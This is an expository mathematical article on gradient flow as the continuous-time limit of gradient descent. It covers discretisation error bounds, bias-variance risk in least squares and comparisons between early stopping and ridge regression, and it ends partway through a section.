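# Continuous-time limits of gradient descent in the theory of optimisation and generalisation

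## Gradient descent as Euler's method for a differential equation

Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a model to data, from a straight line to a neural network with billions of parameters. It starts from some setting of the parameters and repeatedly makes small corrections to improve it. As the corrections shrink and their number grows in proportion, the path of the parameters approaches a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation. Theorists use this equation because they can often solve it, which gives them a formula for the model's error at every moment of training, both on the training data (the subject of optimisation) and on new data (the subject of generalisation). Real training takes finite steps, which raises the question of how accurate each formula is at the step sizes people use.

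Write $w$ for the vector of all the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss $L(w)$ is a single number that measures how badly the model fits the training data with those parameters. In least squares, for instance, it is half the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the observed values. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a short enough move the other way lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that move:

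$$w(k+1) = w(k) - \eta\,\nabla L(w(k)).$$

Here $k$ counts the updates, and the step size $\eta$ (practitioners also say learning rate) is a positive number that the user picks.

### From steps to a flow, and back

Move $w(k)$ to the left-hand side and divide by $\eta$:

$$\frac{w(k+1)-w(k)}{\eta} = -\nabla L(w(k)).$$

Now suppose that each update takes $\eta$ units of time, so that update $k$ happens at time $t = k\eta$. The left-hand side is then the change in $w$ over a short interval divided by the length of the interval, and as $\eta$ goes to zero it becomes a derivative. What comes out is gradient flow:

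$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w).$$

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) derive the flow this way in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, and new papers still begin with the same short derivation. *Learning Gradient Flow* (2026) applies it to engineering design, and *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) uses it to decide when to stop training a network.

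In the scaling $t = k\eta$, the number of updates $k$ must grow as the step size $\eta$ shrinks, so halving $\eta$ doubles the number of updates needed to reach the same flow time $t$. If $k$ stayed fixed, the total movement would shrink to zero with $\eta$. Loss curves from runs at different step sizes should therefore coincide when plotted against $k\eta$ instead of $k$. In the neural-network runs of *Edge Flow* (2026), they coincide during the initial descent but later separate, and runs with larger $\eta$ leave the shared curve at an earlier flow time.

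Gradient descent can also be derived from the differential equation. Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving such equations, computes the current slope, follows it in a straight line for a time $\eta$, then recomputes the slope at the new point. For gradient flow the slope is $-\nabla L(w)$, so each step replaces $w$ by $w - \eta\nabla L(w)$, which is gradient descent. *Acceleration Methods* (2021), a monograph on fast optimisation algorithms, adds that other numerical schemes for the same equation yield other optimisation methods. For theory, the main benefit is that existing theorems bounding the error of Euler's method apply to gradient descent unchanged.

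Gradient flow is an idealisation of gradient descent with small steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against mistaking it for a different algorithmic principle. Results for gradient descent itself need extra conditions on the step size, but the same eigenvalues appear in the results for both.

### One parameter, worked through

Take the loss $L(w) = \tfrac12 s w^2$, a parabola with its minimum at zero. The number $s$ is its curvature, the second derivative. The gradient is $sw$, so every update multiplies $w$ by the same factor $1-\eta s$, while the flow obeys $dw/dt = -sw$:

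$$w(k) = (1-\eta s)^k\, w(0), \qquad w_{\text{flow}}(t) = e^{-st}\,w(0).$$

With $s = 1$ and $w(0) = 1$, the flow reaches $e^{-1} = 0.368$ at time 1. By the same time, gradient descent reaches $0.9^{10} = 0.349$ after ten updates with $\eta = 0.1$, and $0.99^{100} = 0.366$ after a hundred updates with $\eta = 0.01$. Reducing the step size tenfold shrinks the gap about tenfold, which is typical of Euler's method. Descent decays slightly faster than the flow because $1-\eta s$ is slightly smaller than $e^{-\eta s}$.

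Gradient descent no longer follows the flow when the steps are large. At $\eta = 1.9$ the factor is $-0.9$, so the iterates go 1, −0.9, 0.81, −0.729, because each update jumps over the minimum and lands slightly closer to it on the other side. After ten updates $w$ is 0.349, exactly where ten updates at $\eta = 0.1$ left it. But the flow time is now 19, and by then the flow is within $10^{-8}$ of the minimum. At $\eta = 2.1$ the factor is $-1.1$, so the jumps grow and the iterates diverge, with $w$ reaching 2.59 after ten updates. The flow's solution $e^{-st}$ never changes sign or grows when $s$ is positive.

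Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, set out the ranges. Below $\eta = 1/s$ the approach is smooth, at $1/s$ a single update reaches the minimum, and between $1/s$ and $2/s$ the iterates converge while oscillating. Convergence requires $|1-\eta s| < 1$, or in other words

$$s < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

With many parameters, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) takes over the role of $s$, and its largest eigenvalue has a name of its own, sharpness. On a quadratic loss, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, recall, gradient descent oscillates with exponentially growing size along every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. (Neural networks, whose loss is not quadratic, can train right at this threshold without blowing up.)

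Staying close to gradient flow requires $\eta s$ well below 1, which is a stricter condition than stability. At $\eta = 1.9$, the parabola's sharpness is still below the stability threshold of $2/\eta$, but the flow is useless for describing the individual iterates. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes gradient flow as an accurate approximation of network training as long as sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, but this can't be true of every direction separately.

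### What the limit buys

In least squares there are $n$ examples, a matrix $X$ with one row of input features per example, and a vector $y$ of observed values. The loss is $\frac{1}{2n}\|y - Xw\|^2$. Let $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$, the covariance matrix of the features (if they have mean zero), and let $\hat w$ be the shortest vector that minimises the loss. The gradient is then $\hat\Sigma(w - \hat w)$, so one update multiplies the remaining error $w-\hat w$ by the matrix $I - \eta\hat\Sigma$. A thousand updates with a changing step size multiply it by a thousand different matrices. In the limit the whole product collapses into a single matrix exponential, and training from $w(0) = 0$ gives

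$$w(t) = \bigl(I - e^{-t\hat\Sigma}\bigr)\,\hat w.$$

The step size has vanished from the answer, and only the elapsed time remains.

Working with the flow simplifies the analysis only modestly for least squares with a constant step size, since $(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)^k$ is already a closed formula. Ali and colleagues proved one lemma for both the flow and the discrete iterates, and report only that the discrete proof "requires a bit more work". The gain is larger in nonlinear problems, where the discrete iterates usually have no formula and the flow sometimes does. However, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) note in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* that theorists have explicit solutions for only a few of the known limiting regimes for large models.

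Another thing that becomes easy is proving that training makes progress. By the chain rule, along the flow,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} = -\|\nabla L\|^2,$$

so the loss can never rise, whatever its shape. For actual descent the corresponding statement needs a bound $C$ on the curvature. A Taylor expansion then gives

$$L(w(k+1)) \le L(w(k)) - \eta\Bigl(1-\frac{\eta C}{2}\Bigr)\|\nabla L(w(k))\|^2,$$

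which guarantees a decrease only if $\eta < 2/C$. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* (2023) pairs the two statements under the same condition. It is the $2/\eta$ threshold again, this time for losses that need not be quadratic.

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $s_i \ge 0$. With these eigenvectors as coordinate axes, the coupled system separates into one-parameter problems of the kind just solved, and each eigenvector direction, or mode, evolves independently. By time $t$ the flow has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-ts_i}$ of mode $i$'s least-squares solution. This fraction, as a function of the eigenvalue, is the spectral filter, and the unlearned fraction, $e^{-ts_i}$, is the residual factor. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, for example, training to time 5 fits 99.3% of the strong mode and 4.9% of the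 weak one. The same exponential solves a linear model with many outputs, and *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) bases its whole analysis on the difference in speed between modes.

Discrete descent splits into the same modes, with $(1-\eta s_i)^k$ as the residual factor. The strongest mode limits the step size, so the weakest mode converges slowly. Le Cun and colleagues showed that at $\eta = 1/s_{\max}$, the slowest mode needs on the order of $s_{\max}/s_{\min}$ updates, which is 100 in the example. The flow has no step size, so it doesn't show how many updates are needed.

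### Bias and variance

The analysis so far has considered only error on the training data. Studying generalisation requires a true parameter vector $w^*$ to compare with, so suppose that $y = Xw^* + \text{noise}$, where the noise in each observation is independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The risk is the expected squared distance between the fitted $w(t)$ and $w^*$.

Consider one mode with eigenvalue $s_i > 0$, and let $c_i$ be the component of $w^*$ along it. The full least-squares solution has the component $c_i + \epsilon_i$, where the noise $\epsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2/(n s_i)$. Weak modes are therefore the noisy ones. The flow at time $t$ has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-ts_i}$ of signal and noise alike, so its error in this mode is

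$$-e^{-ts_i}c_i + (1-e^{-ts_i})\,\epsilon_i.$$

Square this, average over the noise, and add up the modes. The cross term drops out because the noise has mean zero, and the result is the risk formula of Ali and colleagues:

$$\text{Risk}(t) = \sum_i \left[\, c_i^2\, e^{-2ts_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-ts_i})^2}{s_i} \right].$$

The part with $c_i^2$ is the squared bias, signal that training has not yet learned, and it falls with time. The part with $\sigma^2$ is the variance, noise that training has fitted, and it rises with time. (A mode with eigenvalue zero never moves. Its bias stays for ever and its variance is zero.)

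For a single mode with $s = 1$, $c = 1$ and $\sigma^2/n = 0.5$, the risk starts at 1, falls to 0.33 at about $t = 1.1$, then climbs back towards 0.5. The training loss falls throughout. If we measure the error of predictions on new inputs instead of the error in $w$, the formula has the same two parts, but the covariance of the new inputs weights them.

### How far descent can stray from the flow

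Such a formula applies to real training only if $w(k)$ stays close to $w_{\text{flow}}(k\eta)$. Each Euler step introduces an error proportional to $\eta^2$, which later steps may shrink or amplify. Reaching time $t$ takes $t/\eta$ steps, so if the errors simply add up, the total is proportional to $\eta t$. Published bounds differ mostly in their assumptions about this amplification.

Ali and colleagues take theirs from a textbook theorem about Euler's method for general differential equations. For least squares started at zero, with $\eta < 1/s_{\max}$, every iterate up to time $t$ satisfies

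$$\|w(k) - w_{\text{flow}}(k\eta)\| \le \frac{\eta\,\|X^\top y\|}{2n}\bigl(e^{t s_{\max}} - 1\bigr).$$

At any fixed time the right-hand side goes to zero with $\eta$, which is sufficient to extend the paper's theorems to small enough steps. But the exponential makes it useless as an estimate of the gap in a long run.

In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) showed that, for general losses, the step size that keeps descent within a fixed distance of the flow up to time $t$ depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian near the flow's path. If the loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount (strong convexity), one step size works for all $t$. If the loss is merely convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the permitted step size shrinks as $1/t$. If it can curve downwards, the permitted step size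 may shrink exponentially in $t$. An upside-down parabola shows that this exponential dependence is real and not just a product of the proof. With curvature −1 and a start at $w = 1$, the flow reaches 22,026 at time 10, while descent with $\eta = 0.1$ reaches only 13,781. Both move away from the maximum exponentially fast, so a small early lag grows into a large gap.

Neural-network losses curve downwards in places, but Elkabetz and Cohen argued in 2021 that for networks with suitable activations, started near zero, the flow's path passes through regions that are "roughly convex". In their experiments with simple networks, reducing the step size often changed the trajectory only slightly. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues have since found that in deep learning most of the discrepancy between descent and flow arises after sharpness has reached $2/\eta$, so it comes mainly from the Hessian's largest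 eigenvalue rather than its smallest.

Least squares is convex, so the exponential in its bound must come from the method of proof. The proof uses the Gronwall lemma, a standard inequality that bounds accumulated error as if every step amplified earlier errors by the largest possible factor. *IGT-OMD* (2026) likewise notes, for a related algorithm with delayed gradients, that the lemma does not account for the system's stability.

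A lemma of Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, removes the exponential. Their model is a linear classifier with many classes, and its loss is convex without being quadratic. With $C$ again the bound on curvature and $\eta \le 1/C$, the distance between descent and flow up to time $t$ is at most

$$\tfrac12\, C\,\eta\, t.$$

On a convex loss the gradient never grows along the flow, and in their problem its length is at most 1 at the start, so one Euler step from a point on the curve misses the curve by at most $\tfrac12 C\eta^2$. Convexity also means that a gradient step with $\eta \le 2/C$ never moves two points further apart, so earlier errors don't grow. Adding the errors over $t/\eta$ steps gives the bound $\tfrac12 C\eta t$.

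The argument uses only two properties of logistic regression: convexity and the bound on curvature. For least squares, the same argument gives a bound of $\tfrac12 s_{\max}\eta t$ times the length of the initial gradient, $\|X^\top y\|/n$. The table compares the two bounds with the true value for a single mode with $s = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and an initial gradient of length 1.

| Flow time | Actual gap | Exponential bound | Linear bound |
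|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 7.4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 1,101 | 0.5 |

Even the linear bound greatly overestimates the gap here, because gradient descent and gradient flow converge to the same minimum and the gap shrinks again as they approach it. For one mode with small $\eta s$, a direct calculation gives a largest gap of about $0.18\,\eta s$ times the mode's initial size, at time $1/s$. Both trajectories have exact formulas in least squares, so numerical estimates don't require the general bounds.

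In the classification problem there is no such formula for the iterates, and the times are long. Without noise in the inputs, a class that makes up a share $\pi$ of the examples takes a flow time of roughly $(\log K)/\pi$ to learn when there are $K$ classes. With 2,048 classes, a class with a thousandth of the data needs a time in the thousands, and a bound exponential in that time would be too large to be useful. The linear bound is usable, but guaranteeing a fixed gap with it means shrinking $\eta$ in proportion to $1/t$, so the number of updates grows as $t^2$.

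### Where the method came from

Louis Landweber published gradient descent for linear least squares in 1951 to solve integral equations, and applied mathematicians still call it Landweber iteration. In noisy problems, its iterates approach the true signal at first and then deteriorate as they pick up noise, so users learned to stop it early. Ali and colleagues trace early stopping to a 1974 paper by Strand, and its use in neural networks to Morgan and Bourlard's *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989). Dodier's 1995 paper on linear networks also lists Morgan and Bourlard among the earliest references.

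Their experiment still illustrates variance well. They trained networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes and tested them on the same points with fresh noise. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes through the data, the accuracy of the largest network, which had 128 hidden units, rose from 47.2% to 91.1% on the training points but fell from 40.5% to 28.1% on the test points. In their speech-recognition work, they were already stopping training when performance on held-out data no longer improved.

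The theory for linear models followed within about two years. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, wrote the learning rule as a differential equation, solved it mode by mode, and obtained the generalisation error as a sum of terms $e^{-2ts_i}$, which is the squared-bias half of the risk formula. They also added random noise to the learning rule and found that the extra error it causes grows without limit as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs. Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, studied when to stop training. They showed that the way validation error changes during training depends critically on the initial weights and the characteristics of the noise. Under simple assumptions and with small enough initial weights, the validation error has a single minimum during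 training, so there is one best time to stop.

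## Early stopping and ridge regression in least squares

Even with a best time to stop, early stopping may not be a good way to control noise. The standard alternative in least squares is ridge regression, which fits to convergence but adds a penalty on the length of the coefficient vector. Early stopping often takes less computation. With $n$ examples and $p$ features, one update of gradient descent takes about $np$ operations (Stark and Steinberger, 2025, *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*), while an exact ridge solution takes about $np$ times the smaller of $n$ and $p$. If stopping gives nearly the same accuracy, the penalty is unnecessary. The mode-by-mode formulas allow an unusually exact comparison of the two methods.

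### Two paths from zero to least squares

Written in terms of the data, the flow's solution $w(t) = (I-e^{-t\hat\Sigma})\,\hat w$ becomes

$$w(t) = (X^\top X)^+\bigl(I - e^{-tX^\top X/n}\bigr)X^\top y.$$

As $t$ grows, $w(t)$ approaches the least-squares solution $\hat w = (X^\top X)^+X^\top y$. The superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero.

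Ridge regression minimises

$$\frac1n\|y-Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

and its solution is $(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. Lowering $\lambda$ from infinity to zero also traces a path from zero to $\hat w$. Along both paths each mode of $\hat w$ shrinks by its own factor, and only the spectral filter differs: $1-e^{-ts}$ for the flow and $s/(s+\lambda)$ for ridge.

No choice of $\lambda$ for a given $t$ makes the two filters equal at every eigenvalue. The choice $\lambda = 1/t$ comes close, and makes the ridge filter $ts/(1+ts)$. At $ts = 0.1$, the flow fits 9.5% of a mode and ridge fits 9.1%. At $ts = 1$ the figures are 63% and 50%, and at $ts = 5$ they are 99.3% and 83%. With this choice of $\lambda$, the flow fits every mode with $ts > 0$ more closely than ridge does. Its residual factor decays exponentially in $ts$, while the ridge residual decays only as $1/(1+ts)$.

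There is a neat reason why $1/t$ is the natural match. Suppose someone stops the flow at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. The average filter is then

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,(1-e^{-ts})\,dt = 1-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s} = \frac{s}{s+\lambda},$$

which is exactly ridge. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, credits the identity to Tibshirani and gives it a physical reading: let the flow run, throw it back to zero at random moments at rate $\lambda$, and its long-run average position is the ridge solution. Among random reset schedules of this kind, only exponential waiting times reproduce the ridge filter at every eigenvalue. So ridge is a blend of many stopping times, some much too early and some much too late, which accounts for its more gradual filter.

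### A two-mode example

The risk of the flow, from the previous section, has a ridge counterpart with the same structure. With $c_i$ again the component of the true vector $w^*$ along mode $i$, it is

$$\text{Risk}_{\text{ridge}}(\lambda) = \sum_i\frac{\lambda^2c_i^2 + s_i\sigma^2/n}{(s_i+\lambda)^2},$$

where the first term in the numerator gives the squared bias and the second the variance.

Suppose two modes have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, each has a signal of size 1, and $\sigma^2/n = 0.01$. The full least-squares solution then has noise variance 0.01 in the strong mode and 1 in the weak one, so the weak mode's noise is as large as its signal.

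| Flow time $t$ | Strong mode | Weak mode | Flow, total risk | Ridge at $\lambda=1/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.980 | 1.120 | 1.233 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.828 | 0.838 | 0.851 |
| 69 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.526 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.565 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.845 |
| ∞ | 0.010 | 1 | 1.010 | 1.010 |

By time 10 the strong mode has converged, and after that only the weak mode changes appreciably. The weak mode's risk is $e^{-2x} + (1-e^{-x})^2$ with $x = 0.01t$. It is smallest when $e^{-x} = \tfrac12$, at $t = 100\ln 2 \approx 69$, when training has learned half of the weak mode. Ridge regression does best at $\lambda = 0.01$, where it also shrinks the weak mode by half. Its total risk is then 0.5099, compared with 0.5100 for the flow at its best stopping time.

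In this example, a poorly chosen stopping time raises the risk more than a poorly chosen ridge penalty. Training for three times the best time gives a risk of 0.79, and stopping at a third of it gives 0.68. A ridge penalty three times too large or too small gives 0.635. The flow is more sensitive because its filter is steeper, and this sensitivity matters to anyone who has to guess the noise level.

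### Stopping as a penalty that differs by mode

Every stopped solution is also the exact solution of a penalised problem, just not of the ordinary ridge problem. To find the penalty, ask which $q$ in the ridge filter $s/(s+q)$ reproduces $1-e^{-ts}$. Solving gives

$$q(s) = \frac{s}{e^{ts}-1}.$$

Ali and colleagues write this as a matrix $Q_t$ with the same eigenvectors as $\hat\Sigma$ and eigenvalues $q(s_i)$, so that $w(t)$ minimises $\frac1n\|y-Xw\|^2 + w^\top Q_t w$. For weak modes $q$ is close to $1/t$, and for strong modes it is roughly $se^{-ts}$, which is close to zero. The penalty never exceeds $1/t$ because $e^{ts}-1\ge ts$, so the flow always fits the data more closely than ridge at $\lambda=1/t$.

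In the example at $t=69.3$, the weak mode has a penalty of 0.01, the same as in the best ridge fit, while the strong mode has a penalty of about $8\times10^{-31}$.

A penalty corresponds to a prior belief about the signal. If the noise is normal, the stopped flow is the optimal estimator under the prior that the signal in mode $i$ is normal with variance $(\sigma^2/n)/q(s_i)$. In the example, this variance is 1 in the weak mode and about $10^{28}$ in the strong one. The larger variance is unrealistic, but it does little harm because the data determine the strong coefficient well enough that the prior hardly matters. In general, though, early stopping suits signals that are mostly in the strong modes, while ordinary ridge suits signals of equal size in all modes.

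The same results hold for discrete descent with $\eta<1/s_{\max}$ if $e^{ts}$ is replaced by $(1-\eta s)^{-k}$. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extend the equivalence to changing step sizes, where the residual factor is the product of the terms $1-\eta_j s$. For small steps this product is about $\exp(-s\sum_j\eta_j)$, so the sum of the step sizes used so far replaces flow time. With steps $\eta/k$ the sum grows only as $\eta\log k$, and the residual factor falls as a power of $k$ instead of exponentially. With steps $\eta/k^2$ the sum converges, so weak modes stay partly unlearned however long descent runs, and the schedule has some of the effect of early stopping.

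Sonthalia and colleagues also prove a converse, that gradient descent can reach any ridge solution if each eigenvector direction may have its own step size. This result is more a clarification than a practical method, since anyone who knows the eigenvectors can compute the ridge solution directly.

### Why the flow's risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge

In the table above the flow does worse than its matched ridge fit by a factor of up to 1.37, at $t=200$. Ali and colleagues proved that the factor can never exceed 1.6862, at any time, for any data matrix and any true signal. The noise needs only mean zero, equal variances and no correlation between observations. The proof compares the two risk formulas one mode at a time and rests on two inequalities for a single number $x\ge0$:

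$$e^{-x}\le\frac{1}{1+x},\qquad 1-e^{-x}\le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

The first inequality follows from $e^x\ge1+x$ by taking reciprocals. The second can be seen by plotting the ratio of $1-e^{-x}$ to $x/(1+x)$, which starts at 1, peaks at 1.2985 near $x=1.79$, and then falls back towards 1.

Now put $x = ts_i$ and $\lambda=1/t$. By the first inequality, the flow's squared bias in mode $i$ satisfies

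$$c_i^2e^{-2ts_i}\le\frac{c_i^2}{(1+ts_i)^2} = c_i^2\,\frac{\lambda^2}{(s_i+\lambda)^2},$$

and the right-hand side is ridge's squared bias. By the second, its variance satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\frac{(1-e^{-ts_i})^2}{s_i}\le 1.2985^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\frac{t^2s_i}{(1+ts_i)^2} = 1.6862\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\frac{s_i}{(s_i+\lambda)^2},$$

which is 1.6862 times ridge's variance. Adding up the modes proves the theorem.

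The proof also shows that, at matched settings, the flow never has more bias than ridge, so any excess risk comes from fitting extra noise. The excess is greatest in modes with $ts_i$ near 1.8. A similar guarantee holds for principal component regression, a much cruder filter that keeps modes above a cutoff unchanged and discards the rest. Dhillon and colleagues showed in 2013 that its risk is at most four times that of ridge.

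The same argument covers prediction error at the training inputs, because switching to this error only multiplies the term for mode $i$ by $s_i$ in both formulas. If new inputs have a covariance whose eigenvectors differ from those of $\hat\Sigma$, the errors in different modes can cancel, so a mode-by-mode comparison is not sufficient for predictions on those inputs.

No constant bounds the ratio of gradient flow's risk to ridge regression's risk for every signal, data matrix and distribution of new inputs. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, the flow stops at $t=1$, and every new input points along $v_1+v_2$, so that only the sum of the two coefficient errors matters. Let the signal be $2$ in the first mode and $-1.01$ in the second. Ridge with $\lambda=1$ leaves $1$ and $-1$ unlearned, and these errors cancel, so its predictions have no bias. The flow leaves $0.736$ and $-1.000$, so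 its squared bias is 0.07. As the noise goes to zero, ridge's risk goes to zero but the flow's does not, so the ratio grows without limit.

Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over signals. If $w^*$ is random with mean zero and uncorrelated components of equal variance (a spherical prior), the cross terms between modes average to zero, and the factor 1.6862 holds for new inputs too. They wrote that it was "not clear" whether the result holds for prediction risk in general.

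### When each method gets its best setting

Nobody is obliged to use $\lambda=1/t$, and a fairer contest tunes each method separately. Start by asking what the ideal filter would be. If a method fits a fraction $g$ of mode $i$, its risk there is

$$c_i^2(1-g)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{ns_i}\,g^2,$$

a parabola in $g$ with its minimum at

$$g_i^* = \frac{s_i}{s_i + \sigma^2/(nc_i^2)}.$$

This is the ridge filter with penalty $\sigma^2/(nc_i^2)$. When all the $c_i^2$ are equal, the same penalty is ideal for every mode, and no other filter has lower risk than ridge with that penalty. Under the spherical prior, the $c_i^2$ are equal on average. If the expected squared length of $w^*$ is $r^2$, each $c_i^2$ has mean $r^2/p$, and the ideal penalty is $\lambda^* = \sigma^2p/(r^2n)$. With normal signal and noise, ridge at $\lambda^*$ is the Bayes estimator, so it has the lowest average risk among all methods,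 not only filters.

Under a spherical prior, then, the ratio of the best average risk of the flow to that of ridge is at least 1. Ali and colleagues showed that it is at most 1.2147, by stopping at $t=1/\lambda^*$. Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, a paper mainly about momentum, noticed that nothing singles out this stopping time. Stop instead at $t=\tau/\lambda^*$, write $x = s/\lambda^*$, and the ratio of the two risks in one mode is

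$$(1+x)\left[e^{-2\tau x}+\frac{(1-e^{-\tau x})^2}{x}\right].$$

The worst case over $x$ is smallest at a $\tau$ of about 0.46, where it equals 1.0786. It makes sense for the flow to stop earlier than $1/\lambda^*$, since at equal settings it fits more than ridge does. With equal signal expected in every direction, the average estimation risk of tuned early stopping is therefore at most 8% higher than that of tuned ridge.

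In simulations, the risk of gradient flow was even closer to that of ridge regression. Ali and colleagues drew Gaussian features with $n=500$, $p=1000$ and $\sigma^2=r^2=1$, and tried 200 settings of each method. At $\lambda=1/t$ the largest ratio of the flow's risk to ridge's along the path was 1.2164, and the ratio of their minimum risks was 1.0036. These ratios slightly understate the flow's relative excess risk. With twice as many features as examples, at least half the eigenvalues are zero, and those modes add the same 0.5 to both risks at every setting. But the results were similar with $n=1000$ and $p=500$, which is a case without this shared term, and with heavy-tailed or binary features. Risk curves computed from the limiting distribution of eigenvalues, as $n$ and $p$ grow together, coincided with the simulated ones.

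When Ali and colleagues matched solutions by the length of the coefficient vector instead of by $\lambda=1/t$, the largest ratio anywhere on the path fell to 1.0050. They had no theory to explain why the agreement was so much closer.

The gap is small but it doesn't vanish. Stark and Steinberger prove that, under a spherical prior, descent without a penalty never quite equals tuned ridge unless all the nonzero eigenvalues are the same. For the flow the reason is elementary. To match ridge in a mode, the stopping time must satisfy $e^{ts}=1+s/\lambda^*$. An exponential curve and a straight line that meet at $s=0$ can meet at most once more, so one stopping time can be ideal for one nonzero eigenvalue only. (A kernel model studied in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) has a similar strict gap in favour of ridge.)

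Their main result concerns doing both, that is, running descent on the penalised loss. If the penalty is at least $\lambda^*$ and the step size at most $1/(s_{\max}+\lambda)$, the expected test error falls at every step, and stopping early has no benefit. This looks odd at first, since the bias still falls and the variance still rises. The parabola above explains it. With penalty $\lambda^*$, the flow's filter in mode $i$ climbs from zero towards $g_i^*$ and never passes it, so the risk slides down one side of the parabola all the way. Its excess over the ideal value in that mode is

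$$c_i^2\,g_i^*\,e^{-2t(s_i+\lambda^*)},$$

with $c_i^2$ replaced by its average under the prior. Without a penalty the filter climbs on to 1, overshoots $g_i^*$, and the familiar U-shaped test curve appears.

$\lambda^*$ depends on the noise level and the signal strength, which are unknown in advance. Stark and Steinberger estimate both from the data, using roughly as much computation as one exact ridge fit. This is much less than cross-validation over a fine grid requires, but it loses part of the computational saving that made descent attractive. Their guarantees also fail in some cases, such as when $w^*$ aligns with the leading eigenvector of the data.

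Tuning over a finite list of candidates can even reverse the ranking. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2021), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, kept the spherical prior, so that perfectly tuned ridge is optimal, but compared the best of $k$ descent iterates with the best of $k$ ridge fits whose penalties are evenly spaced. They measured each method's excess risk over ideal ridge. When the eigenvalues decay slowly, as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$, and the noise is low, descent has the smaller excess risk by an arbitrarily large factor. With $\alpha>1$, ridge has the smaller excess risk, again by an arbitrarily large factor. These results depend partly on whether a grid point falls near $\lambda^*$, and logarithmically spaced penalties would give different numbers. They still show that the optimality of ridge depends on ideal tuning, which real users don't have.

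### Signals that ridge handles badly

The comparison so far has mostly assumed equal signal in every direction, which is the best case for ridge. The table below uses the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the noise level from the worked example, but varies how the signal is distributed across directions. It shows each method with optimal tuning.

| Where the signal is | Best flow risk | Best ridge risk |
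|---|---|---|
| Size 1 in both modes | 0.5100 | 0.5099 |
| Size 1 in the strong mode only | 0.0114 | 0.0248 |
| Size 1 in the weak mode only | 0.5100 | 0.5098 |

Where ridge has the lower risk, the difference is only in the fourth decimal place. When the signal is in the strong mode, however, ridge has more than twice the flow's risk, and each risk includes about 0.01 of noise that no filter could avoid. The flow can stop at $t\approx3.7$, when it has learned 97.6% of the strong mode and only 3.7% of the weak one, which carries no signal. Ridge can't separate the modes as well, because the penalty it needs to keep out the weak mode's noise, near 0.1, also shrinks the strong coefficient by 9%.

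Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, turn this asymmetry into a general theorem and answer the question about new inputs that Ali and colleagues had left open. They draw the training inputs at random from the same distribution as the test inputs. With high probability over that draw, for every ridge penalty $\lambda\ge0$ there is a stopping time at which the expected test error of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge. This holds for any direction of the true signal.

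This is consistent with the cancelling example above, where the new inputs were unrelated to the training data, because the theorem assumes that the two share a distribution. It also assumes that the inputs have independent, light-tailed components once rescaled by their covariance, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded above. The constant can exceed 1.69, and it depends on the distribution and on this bound, but not on $n$, $p$ or the eigenvalues.

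The proof again uses the penalty per mode. Where ridge has $s+1/t$, the flow effectively has $s+q(s) = s/(1-e^{-ts})$. This is at most $s+1/t$, and at least half of it, because it is at least as large as both $s$ and $1/t$. The factors by which the two methods shrink each mode are therefore within a factor of 2 of each other, and this remains true when the training and test covariances have different eigenvectors. Wu and colleagues use a discrete-step version of this comparison to derive an upper bound on the error of descent, which matches a known lower bound for ridge up to constants. They treat separately the case where ridge fits so much noise that its error is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. Descent can then stop at time zero, because the cap on the signal bounds the error of predicting zero.

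In the other direction no constant exists. Suppose that the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall as $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, and let a number $\rho\ge0$ describe how strongly the signal concentrates in the leading modes, with larger $\rho$ meaning more concentration. In the worst case over such problems, the lowest error any method can achieve shrinks with the number of examples as

$$n^{-2a\rho/(1+2a\rho)}.$$

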